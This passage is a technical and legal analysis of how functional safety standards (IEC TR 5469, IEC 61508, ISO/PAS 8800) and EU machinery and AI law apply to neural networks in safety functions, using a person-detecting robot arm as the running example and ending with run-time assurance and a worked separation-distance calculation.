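The scheme can in principle also cover the insulin pump, because IEC 61508's definition of equipment under control includes medical equipment. Suppose a neural network sets the doses, and conventional code caps each dose and suspends delivery when glucose falls. The cap and the suspension are safety functions, and the network is outside them. But a network that gives too much insulin lowers glucose and triggers the suspension more often, so level C fits better than level D. At level C, a pump that keeps adapting its network to the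 wearer would go beyond what the table allows.

Too little insulin is a harder case because neither the cap nor the suspension helps if the network underdoses for hours. Without another safeguard, only the network keeps the wearer in a safe state. That role is close to the definition of a safety function and would put the network at level A1. A conventional alarm, combined with an automatic return to a fixed background dose, would make the wearer's safety depend less on the network.

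### How to set acceptance criteria for class II

Clause 7 of TR 5469 uses three stages to describe AI components that existing standards do not fully cover. Data acquisition supplies the inputs. Knowledge induction, which includes training, combines data with human expertise to produce a model. Processing turns new inputs into outputs. These stages, which are not a development schedule, mainly serve to draw attention to the data, an area that conventional software standards largely omit.

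Engineers begin by listing desirable properties for each stage. They link each property to more specific topics, choose methods that address those topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. For the camera, the process might look like this:

- In data acquisition, the property is completeness and the topic is the postures people adopt near the arm. The engineers compare the image collection with the hazard analysis, and require at least 2,000 images of each posture in each kind of lighting.
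- In knowledge induction, the property is repeatability. The engineers train the network ten times from different random starting values, and reject the design if any of the ten misses noticeably more people than the others.
- In processing, the property is a trustworthy estimate of uncertainty. The engineers set a limit during development, and the arm stops whenever the network's estimated uncertainty exceeds it.

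Under clause 7.3, showing that the arm is safe enough also requires an overall argument, for example in an assurance case, that criteria like these fit a general standard of acceptable risk. One such standard requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones.

This last step is the difficult one. At ten entries an hour, the camera may miss only one in 10 million. A test with 100,000 staged entries and no misses shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is no more than about 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the allowed rate. The safety argument must therefore also rely on something besides this test, and clause 7.3 leaves that choice to the engineers.

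### The objection from German accident prevention

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, the two experts from the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised the scheme in their 2022 article for KAN, while TR 5469 was still a draft. They objected that a component's class depends only on whether it complies with existing or future safety standards, and not on features of the technology, such as the complexity that makes deep learning hard to evaluate. Those standards do not yet address AI, which was the reason for writing TR 5469. They also objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. They suggested clause 8, which discusses the characteristics of AI systems and the risks these create, as a better basis for judging AI technologies.

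The text published in 2024 partly answers the objection about features. A note to the usage levels describes the factors in clause 8 as highly relevant to the classification, and these include explainability, the complexity of the environment and the maturity of the technology. Clause 8.1.2 also ties class I to whether people can understand and verify a model's parameters, which is a feature of the technology. But the class definitions still refer to fit with standards, so a network could move from class III to class II because somebody publishes a new test method, even if the network itself hasn't changed.

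A defender of the scheme could reply that an assessor needs to know which rules are available, and can learn this from the class but not from a list of technical features. In practice the two approaches would often give the same result, since the existing standards can usually handle a model that people can understand.

The objection about risk is stronger for class II than for class I. In class I, the existing standards already match the effort to the danger through the safety integrity level. In class II, two cameras at level A1 are in the same cell of the table even if one protects fingers from a slow gripper and the other a worker's head from a press. Engineers will assign the press a higher safety integrity level, but they have no agreed list of AI methods that gets stricter as the level rises.

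### The third edition of IEC 61508

The revision of IEC 61508 gives the classes more weight. IEC (2026) lists Part 1 of the third edition as still in development. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC gives no outcome. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published standard.

The draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated in February 2025 applies the standard to class I software without further conditions. It applies the standard to class II only "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440", a technical specification on AI and functional safety. The quoted sentence does not mention class III, so that class appears to be outside the scope.

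If the final definitions follow TR 5469, the draft's scope is partly circular. Class I is software that engineers can develop under existing functional safety standards, and IEC 61508 is the most general of these, so the draft would apply IEC 61508 to software that is suitable for IEC 61508. To establish that a fitted dosing formula is in class I, a manufacturer could not just cite the scope and would first have to show that engineers can specify, review and test the formula as Part 3 requires.

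The scope of the 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, can be read two ways, neither of which matches Part 1, which covers class II with conditions. The version IEC released for comment says the standard applies to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon. Read literally, this covers all three classes. The words "does not apply to" may have been left out after the semicolon, which would mean classes II and III are excluded.

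The IEC summary of the final draft confirms that the scope of Part 1 still deals with artificial intelligence through a "software technology class". It says the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The third edition will therefore not contain its own techniques for neural networks.

Several other changes to Part 3 still affect learned software. According to IEC (2026), the new edition adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and for the offline tools that engineers use in development. Both matter to a company that retrains its model every few months. The list of changes also includes guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that phrase refers to software that engineers configure with data, such as a table of signal settings for a railway station, not to machine learning.

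### TS 22440, the missing piece

TS 22440 is supposed to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC deleted the original project for a single document and registered new projects for Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance. Part 3, which will contain examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

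BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 describes a joint working group between the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. The proposed guidance covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, with details on machine learning and general remarks on how security threats can affect safety. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 also covers those uses, and engineers are to apply it together with the relevant functional safety standards.

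*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 paper on railway applications, described TS 22440 as still under development and TR 5469 as the interim guidance. If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 and keeps the wording of the 2025 draft, makers of class II software will face a standard that depends on unpublished requirements.

The consequence is serious because IEC 61508 assesses software by the methods used to develop it rather than by a measured failure rate. IEC's draft of Part 1 lets engineers claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if they have met all the standard's requirements. For class II software, these would include the requirements of TS 22440. The camera's maker could not meet them all, so it could not claim SIL 2 for the trained network by this route.

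A note to the same scope, also in the version that IEC put out for comment in Britain, does however allow safety integrity levels for hardware that runs software of any class. A chip maker could therefore sell a processor suitable for SIL 2 functions, and a robot maker could run a class III network on it, but the processor's rating would not be evidence that the network recognises people.

In the meantime, the camera's maker could draw up additional requirements from TR 5469 and defend them in a safety case, which the draft accepts as a way to show conformity. But the assessor has no agreed text to check the requirements against for completeness, and a different assessor might ask for more.

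Putting the AI requirements in a separate document is defensible because methods for testing neural networks change faster than a base standard whose last edition dates from 2010, and experts can revise a technical specification without reopening all of IEC 61508. But the draft of Part 1 doesn't make clear how binding the specification is meant to be. The scope calls for the specification's "additional requirements", yet the specification is missing from the list of normative references, the documents whose content counts as part of the standard's own requirements.

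### How the car industry did it

Carmakers already have a dedicated document, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*), published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue before a full standard exists. Unlike TR 5469, it contains requirements for conformity.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's state of charge, explains how ISO/PAS 8800 fits with two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian in glare. Engineers first decide which parts of a system they can develop under ISO 26262 as it stands and which parts need the adaptations in ISO/PAS 8800. They then assign specific safety requirements to the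 AI system.

That first decision resembles the line between class I and class II. ISO/PAS 8800 then follows the AI system's life cycle, from safety requirements through architecture and testing to operation. It treats data sets almost like products, with their own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification and maintenance. A separate clause covers the assurance argument, including what kinds of evidence it can use and how numerical targets relate to qualitative reasoning.

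ISO/PAS 8800 also covers what happens after vehicles are sold, including collecting data from them on the road, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the AI before it goes back into use. A robot maker could update a frozen person detector in much the same way. However, ISO/PAS 8800 is under revision. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts, one for definitions and concepts and the other for general requirements.

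## What does the EU Machinery Regulation require?

Robot makers have no equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800, but from 20 January 2027 they will be subject to the Machinery Regulation, which refers to machine learning by name. The Regulation does not use safety integrity levels or technology classes. Much of how it applies to learned software depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which it does not define.

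### Which systems need an outside assessor?

Part A, the stricter of the two lists in Annex I, has six items. Four cover mechanical products such as vehicle servicing lifts. In the European Union's consolidated text, items 5 and 6 cover systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour.

Item 5 covers safety components, which are parts or software sold separately to perform a safety function. Item 6 covers systems that a machine builder embeds in its own machine and that have not been sold separately. A company that sells the person-detecting camera to robot makers would therefore look at item 5, and a robot maker that trains its own detector would look at item 6. Under item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole robot, according to the *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) from the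 European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery.

Both items apply only to systems that perform a safety function. As long as a conventional scanner stops the arm, the network that plans the arm's motion doesn't perform one, so neither item applies to it, even if it keeps learning on the factory floor.

A category belongs in Part A only if it presents a serious inherent risk, which the Commission judges from the probability and severity of harm. Article 6(7) also requires at least one of these conditions:

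- No harmonised standards or common specifications (the Commission's substitute for missing standards) cover the relevant requirements.
- Some risk remains after the protective measures, and accident data show that it keeps causing similar serious injuries.
- Manufacturers keep applying the standards wrongly, and market surveillance has not solved the problem within a reasonable time.
- The existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new category or technology.

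A category that poses a serious risk but meets none of these conditions goes into Part B, the less strict list. A new technology has few products in use, so it has few accident records and little evidence of misapplied standards. The case for listing learned safety systems therefore depends mainly on the lack of standards and on uncertainty in the methods for assessing their risks. The Commission can also move a category from one list to the other. If good standards for learned detectors appeared and the assessment methods matured, there would no longer be a legal ground for compulsory outside assessment.

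### What a notified body examines

The manufacturer of a Part A product can choose among three procedures under Article 25(2). An EU type-examination covers the technical documentation and a specimen that represents the planned production, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches the approved type. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. Unit verification suits a robot cell built once for one customer.

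Annex VII sets out the type-examination. If the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard, the notified body checks that it applied the standard correctly. If the manufacturer has found its own solution, the notified body must examine and test whether that solution meets the essential requirements. The maker of a learned person detector has no suitable standard to follow, so the notified body must judge whether the maker's own design and test plan are good enough. The Regulation sets no failure rate or minimum number of test images, so one notified body might accept 100,000 staged entries into the robot's zone while another might insist on more. The manufacturer chooses which notified body to apply to, but must declare that it has not lodged the same application with any other.

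A certificate lasts for up to five years and can carry conditions, such as a minimum light level for the camera. The manufacturer must report every modification that may affect conformity, and each one needs additional approval. A company that ships a retrained model every month could need 60 approvals during the life of one certificate. Full quality assurance may suit such a company better, because the notified body approves the company's process for designing and testing versions.

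The notified body must also keep up with the state of the art. For example, if a new test method shows that a certain kind of detector often misses crouching people, the notified body must decide whether the approved camera needs further investigation, even though nobody has changed it.

### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

"Self-evolving" can be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or broadly, to cover any system that got its behaviour from machine learning, including a frozen model. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company that would gain business if more products needed outside assessment, favours the broad reading. It notes that the vast majority of models adapt their parameters only before deployment.

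The wording of the Regulation favours the narrow reading, under which a frozen network is not "self-evolving" because it does not change by itself. If the legislators had meant to cover every trained model, they could have written "using machine learning" and left out "self-evolving". Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that, when the machine goes on sale, are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which means the evolution happens after the sale.

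The purpose of the list supports the broad reading. Missing standards and uncertain risk assessment are as much a problem for a frozen detector as for one that keeps learning, since nobody can define "person" in terms of pixels in either case.

The narrow reading also leaves items 5 and 6 with very little to cover, because Section 1.2.1 of Annex III would rule out most of the products that need outside assessment under those items. That section prohibits changes that a machine makes to its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. A detector that keeps relearning what a person looks like could hardly meet that condition.

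A defender of the narrow reading could reply that some learning is harmless. For example, a detector might be able to learn only to stop the arm sooner. Such a product would be legal, and it would make sense for an outsider to check that the limit holds. Items 5 and 6 would therefore still cover some products, though few.

The two readings lead to these results for the robot arm:

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
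|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector in a camera that a company sells separately | Part B: notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement | Part A: always a notified body |
| Frozen detector that the robot maker builds in | Probably on neither list: the manufacturer assesses it | Part A: always a notified body, for the detector only |
| Detector with continuing learning | Part A: always a notified body | The same |
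| Motion planner alongside a conventional scanner | On neither list: the manufacturer assesses it | The same |

The separate camera is in Part B on the narrow reading because item 15 covers protective devices that detect people. Its maker will need a notified body on either reading until a harmonised standard fully covers learned detection. When an industry representative asked in April 2025 whether manufacturers would be exempt if standards came late, the Commission replied that this was not legally possible (European Commission, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2025).

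The dispute therefore matters most for the built-in detector. Industrial robots are on neither list, and item 15 seems to cover only devices sold as products. On the narrow reading, a robot maker could avoid a notified body by training its own detector instead of buying a camera from a specialist. The legislators seem unlikely to have wanted that, which is another argument for the broad reading.

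### Who could settle the dispute?

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and one of the groups drafting it deals with AI in safety functions. That group's members disagreed so much that its leader wrote a base text for them to comment on, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The report refers to a "wide variety of positions" but does not describe them.

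The Commission's expert group on machinery approved the first four chapters of the guide to the Regulation on 5 November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the text on AI safety functions still lacked full approval in October. One of the published chapters covers section 1.2.1, but only its points on outside interference and software logs, not those on learning. Neither of the notified bodies' two information sheets on items 5 and 6 defines "self-evolving".

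Even a finished guide would not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. So an authority or a court could later disagree with a manufacturer that follows the narrow reading.

Because of this uncertainty, industry associations have asked that the AI provisions not apply until at least 24 months after the guide settles how to interpret them, according to IBF Solutions. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that AI in safety functions may behave unpredictably or wrongly unless it is properly designed, tested and monitored. The European Union amended the Regulation in July 2026 but left the starting date unchanged.

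### What the machine must do

Annex III applies to all machinery, whoever assesses it. Some of its requirements apply only to machinery with self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, whether or not the learned software performs a safety function. A motion planner that keeps learning must therefore meet them even though no notified body has to check it. On the broad reading, a frozen planner must meet them too.

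The evidence starts with the manufacturer's risk assessment, which must include hazards that could arise later from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, provided they are foreseeable at the time of sale. For instance, an engineer can foresee that a planner that learns to save time will try faster movements and shorter paths, some of them closer to the workbench. The assessment need not cover changes that nobody could have foreseen, which are arguably the greater worry with learned software.

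Section 1.2.1 requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This rule applies to all control systems and permits continuing learning in principle, but the manufacturer needs evidence about every version of the network that the learning could produce. A fixed outer limit is easier to defend. If conventional software caps a robot arm's speed, its planner can learn any behavior that stays below the cap.

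The same section adds three requirements for self-evolving systems. One is that the control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. This also favours conventional limits, since an engineer can check a boundary in the joint controller without knowing anything about the network.

The machine must also record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and the records must remain available for one year. The Regulation does not specify how detailed they must be. A network that processes 30 camera pictures a second makes about 950 million decisions a year. Storing the time and result of each decision in 16 bytes would take about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, but storing the pictures at one megabyte each would take about 950 terabytes. Without the pictures, an inspector could tell that the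 network detected nobody at a certain moment, but not whether somebody was there. A sensible compromise would be to keep pictures from before and after every stop and near miss, although this would lose the cases in which the network missed a person and nothing happened.

The records may be used only to show a national authority that the machinery conforms, after the authority makes a reasoned request. This provision does not give injured workers a right to see them. A separate rule for all machinery requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale. Each entry must remain available for five years.

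Finally, the regulation requires that the machine can be corrected at all times to maintain its inherent safety. A network can't be fixed by editing a faulty line of code, and retraining takes time and can introduce new errors. The manufacturer could more easily meet the requirement by providing a way to restore an earlier version or to switch off the learned function and run the arm slowly.

Section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, "such as what it is going to do and why". The robot arm could project its next path onto the floor and show "fetching part from bin 3" on a screen. Conventional software can supply this kind of task-level reason. The requirement does not cover how the network arrived at the path, or whether the displayed reason must match the network's computation.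 An explanation that reassures the operator but has little to do with the computation might therefore pass.

All these requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. The maker of the camera would find it hard to use this exception, because a laser scanner can already protect people around many robot arms.

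### Changes after the sale

A conformity assessment describes a product at one point in time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies this as a problem for the AI Act, because systems that keep learning change by design. The Act requires no new assessment for changes the provider determined in advance. According to the paper, the Commission has not yet explained whether drift counts as "foreseen" when its limits are known but its course is not.

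The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The modification must also make further protection necessary, such as a new protective device that involves changes to the safety control system. Anyone who makes a substantial modification in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

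Suppose a factory retrains the camera on pictures of its new work clothes, a change the camera's maker never planned for. If the retrained camera misses so many people that the arm also needs a scanner connected to the stop circuit, the factory has probably made a substantial modification and must have the system assessed again. Gradual drift in a network that was sold to keep learning is harder to classify, because the manufacturer planned for the learning but not for the particular result.

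### What the manufacturer must document

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Every manufacturer must include the risk assessment, the design and the test results. Point (n), the most useful for learned software, applies to sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous machinery whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data. For this machinery, the manufacturer must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and the processes used to develop, test and validate it.

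Point (n) does not mention self-evolving behaviour, so it applies to the frozen camera on either reading. An assessor can use it to find out where the training pictures came from and which postures they include. But the Regulation requires only a description, not the pictures themselves, and it gives no criteria for good data.

Point (m) covers the source code or programming logic of safety-related software. A national authority can obtain it with a reasoned request if it needs it to check compliance. Article 3(35) defines source code as the installed version of the software, written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The program that loads the camera's network and feeds it pictures fits this definition. The network's trained weights, the parameters that determine what it detects, do not fit it because they are perhaps millions of numbers that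 no engineer wrote in a programming language and nobody can understand by reading.

"Programming logic" might cover the weights, because they determine what the software does, but the Regulation does not define the term. A manufacturer could argue that the network's structure and a description of its training are enough. An authority that wants the weights has a better argument in Article 10(10), which requires manufacturers to supply all information and documentation necessary to demonstrate conformity. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III also fits the weights well, since it requires manufacturers to protect compliance-critical software and data from corruption.

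With access to the weights, an authority could run its own tests and confirm which version was installed at the time of an accident. But the Regulation's rules on source code are based on the assumption that a person can learn something about safety by reading the software, which is mostly untrue for a neural network.

### The AI Act's requirements move into machinery law

The rules on learned software will change again by August 2028. An annex to the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, which include medical devices, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. For products in Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply, and the requirements have to be written into the product laws instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also obliges the Commission to add the high-risk requirements to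 Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council.

The core requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. For the person-detecting camera they would mean roughly the following:

| Article | Subject | What it would mean for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the camera's life, and test it against thresholds set beforehand |
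| 10 | Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative pictures, as complete and free of errors as possible |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Show before the sale how the camera meets the requirements, and keep the documents up to date |
| 12 | Records | Log relevant events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Tell the factory how accurate the camera is and where it performs poorly |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let people monitor the camera, override it and stop it |
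| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently, cope with errors and resist attacks |

Some of the AI Act's requirements, such as records and protection against attacks, overlap with the Machinery Regulation's. Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act would add the most. The manufacturer must already describe its data and tests. Under these articles, it would also have to show that the data represent the people and conditions the camera will encounter, and that the camera meets thresholds the manufacturer chose before testing. The AI Act doesn't set those thresholds, so there would still be disagreement about how many people the camera can acceptably miss.

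The delegated acts must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logging, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These rules fit awkwardly into Annex III, which covers how machines are designed and built. A manufacturer can design a camera to keep a log, but accident reporting is something the company does after the machine is sold.

### Which AI systems will the new rules cover?

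The new requirements will cover only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. In general, the system must be a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need third-party assessment. The dispute over frozen models therefore also affects these rules. On the narrow reading, a robot maker that builds in its own frozen detector needs no third party, so the detector would not be high-risk and the new requirements would not apply to it.

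The amending regulation also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if the provider means it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A recital, which explains the law but is not an operative rule, excludes systems that serve only user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience.

By this test the camera is a safety component and the motion planner does not perform a safety function. But the second part of the definition, which the amendment leaves unchanged, also covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers people. A planner that can swing the arm too fast might still come under that part, so the amendment may narrow the definition less than the recital suggests.

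The ETUC criticises these changes in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake does not engage. The ETUC fears any further narrowing of the definition could leave such a system outside the high-risk category. Under the present wording, a brake intended to prevent collisions clearly performs a safety function. However, the definition relies on the purpose the provider declares, so a manufacturer could market the same software as a driver assistance feature.

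### The case for the change and the case against it

The amending regulation justifies the move by citing overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of machinery. Manufacturers' AI requirements will eventually be in the same annex as their other safety requirements. Legislators' negotiations stalled over the change in late April 2026, with centre-right members of the European Parliament in favour of moving certain product laws to Section B, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View 30 April 2026* (2026).

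The ETUC replies that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate work. The amending regulation supports this, since it lists provisions that let companies combine AI risk management and quality management with their existing systems. It is therefore unclear how much paperwork the move will save.

The ETUC also objects to a two-year gap in which machinery has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This objection is partly overstated. The Machinery Regulation already contains the rules on learning, records and correction, although on the narrow reading they would not cover the forklift's frozen software. The same amending regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the delegated acts, so machinery that had stayed in Section A would not have had to meet those requirements any earlier.

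The stronger objection is that the Commission could be late or leave something out. Under the AI Act, the requirements would have applied automatically on that date, but now they depend on delegated acts that the Commission has to write and that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, which gives the Commission some freedom in adapting the requirements to machinery. The ETUC wants a clear timetable and a public account of how each safeguard will carry over.

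The change has also made one of the notified bodies' information sheets out of date. Under that sheet, machinery bodies may check AI systems against the AI Act's high-risk requirements without becoming notified bodies under that act. The sheet relies on Article 43 of the AI Act, which no longer applies to machinery. Until the delegated acts apply, the legal basis for the assessment is the Machinery Regulation in its current form.

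### Which standards can manufacturers use?

In January 2025 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the new Regulation, including some for AI-powered safety features. These were to build on general standards for the AI Act. The high-priority work was due by 20 January 2026. But in April 2025 a representative of the two organisations knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

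Existing machinery standards will mostly carry over. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), experts have compared about 670 of them with the new Regulation, and the Commission plans to cite them with restrictions where they fall short, for example on AI. A robot standard could then give a presumption of conformity for guards and stop circuits, but not for a learned detector. The Commission expected to cite the first standards in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Inside the Machinery Expert Group meeting* by CEA, a British trade association for construction equipment.

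In the meantime, standards for the AI Act can give machinery a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites them. Those standards are late as well, and the amending regulation gives the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. The arrangement is also logically weak, because the presumption concerns Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add most of them. The ETUC points out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace a missing one.

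If the standards organisations miss their deadline and no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable period, the Commission can write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity.

### Certified learned safety components

The representative of CEN and CENELEC suggested that standards work was lacking because AI-based safety systems did not appear to be in use in many machines. This was an impression from April 2025, not a survey finding, so a notified body may already have certified a learned component.

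Outsiders would have difficulty finding out what such a certificate was based on. Annex VII requires notified bodies to report certificates to their supervising authority, but not to publish them. They need the manufacturer's agreement to release the evaluation report, which describes the tests and their results. The certificate must identify the product, the standards applied and any conditions, but it need not state a safety integrity level or performance level.

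A certificate for a camera "with AI" might cover a trained network that stops the machine by itself. It might instead cover only the camera's electronics, or a conventional distance measurement that stops the machine while the network just labels the objects in view. Only the first kind of certificate shows that an assessor has accepted evidence that a learned system can protect people.

Certificates under the old Machinery Directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not show that a product meets the new requirements on AI. According to the European Commission, manufacturers can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, only cybersecurity or both. A notified body would then have to certify separately that the learned part of an older product meets the new law.

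## Can conventional safeguards carry the safety case instead?

A manufacturer can avoid most of these questions by keeping the network out of the safety function. In the first version of the robot arm, a network moves the arm and a conventional laser scanner stops it. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because safety depends on a safeguard that acts while the machine is running, not on earlier evidence about the network. It can carry the safety case for many industrial arms, but only if a sensor can detect the hazard and stopping does no harm.

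### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" presents the Simplex architecture, which combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). A complex controller performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. A simple fallback controller may perform worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. A decision module chooses which of the two controls the machine.

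The decision module monitors the machine's state and the complex controller's proposed commands. If a command could lead to danger, the module switches to the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that it can switch back once the machine is safe and stable again. For the robot arm, the complex controller is the motion network, the fallback is to cut the power and apply the brakes, and the scanner and its stop circuit act as the decision module. A fallback can also be a manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground by rolling and pulling up.

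*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching rule as the key challenge. Even a perfect fallback can't prevent an accident if the module switches to it too late. For autonomous vehicles, the paper's rule is to calculate every position the vehicle could reach in the near future, and to switch if that region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

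Engineers disagree about how much of the design they must verify in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, one school of thought requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the decision logic, so that the complex controller can remain unverified. Another makes no assumptions about the fallback either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

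Other evidence about the network is still useful when a system has run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time assurance as a complement to testing and verification while realistic learned systems cannot be completely verified. Tests can reveal how the network tends to fail, which helps engineers set the monitor's thresholds.

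### Monitors, limits and redundancy in TR 5469

Under Clause 10 of TR 5469, an architecture that can tolerate a failure is preferable to improving the AI alone. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes three options, which engineers can use separately or together.

Clause 10.2.2 covers monitors that detect a problem and switch to a fallback. A monitor can check whether the network's inputs resemble its training data, but simple limits on each input are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data. It can also check the outputs, for example by comparing a commanded speed with a fixed limit. Monitoring the network's internal activity or its uncertainty estimate is also possible, but risky because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor must act while the machine can still reach a safe state. Because a moving arm has momentum, the monitor must trigger the fallback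 before the arm reaches a boundary.

Under clause 10.2.3 of TR 5469, a supervisor confines the network to a set of safe actions. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the network behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a network. For machines with momentum, it suggests barrier functions, which calculate limits from the machine's position and motion together.

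Clause 10.2.4 covers redundancy, such as having several networks vote on an output. Different teams can train the networks on different data, with different labelling rules and sensors, to make shared errors less likely. Voting is more useful for detecting people than for planning motion, because two good planners may choose different paths.

### The separation distance for the robot arm

For the arm with the scanner, the switching rule is a distance. The arm must start to stop while the person is still far enough away for it to finish stopping. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives the formula, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out as:

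S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the arm stops, S_r is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

This worked example takes three assumed values from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), which used a UR10e industrial arm: a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a braking deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. At that deceleration, a robot arm moving at v metres per second stops in v/2.5 seconds and travels v²/5 metres while braking. A scanner near the floor detects legs, so C must allow for a person's outstretched arm, here 0.85 metres. The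 example also assumes 0.10 metres for the scanner's measurement error and 0.01 metres for error in the robot's position.

| Term | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| S_h, person's movement | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) = 0.88 m | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.80) = 1.52 m |
| S_r, arm's movement before braking | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| S_s, braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| C, reach past the sensor's detection point | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
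| Z_d + Z_r, uncertainty | 0.11 m | 0.11 m |
| Total | 2.19 m | 3.58 m |

The calculation uses the arm's speed and braking performance but no information about the network. Even if the network chooses a strange path or suddenly reverses the arm, the arm will stop before a person walking towards it can touch it, as long as it moves no faster than 1 metre per second and brakes as assumed.

The conventional speed limit is therefore a safety function too. Suppose the integrator, the company that installs the arm, sets the scanner for an arm speed of 1 metre per second but leaves out the speed limit, and the network drives the arm at 2 metres per second. After the scanner detects someone 2.19 metres away, the person and the arm could together cover 2.62 metres before the arm stops, so they could collide. A heavy casting in the gripper could also lengthen the braking distance.

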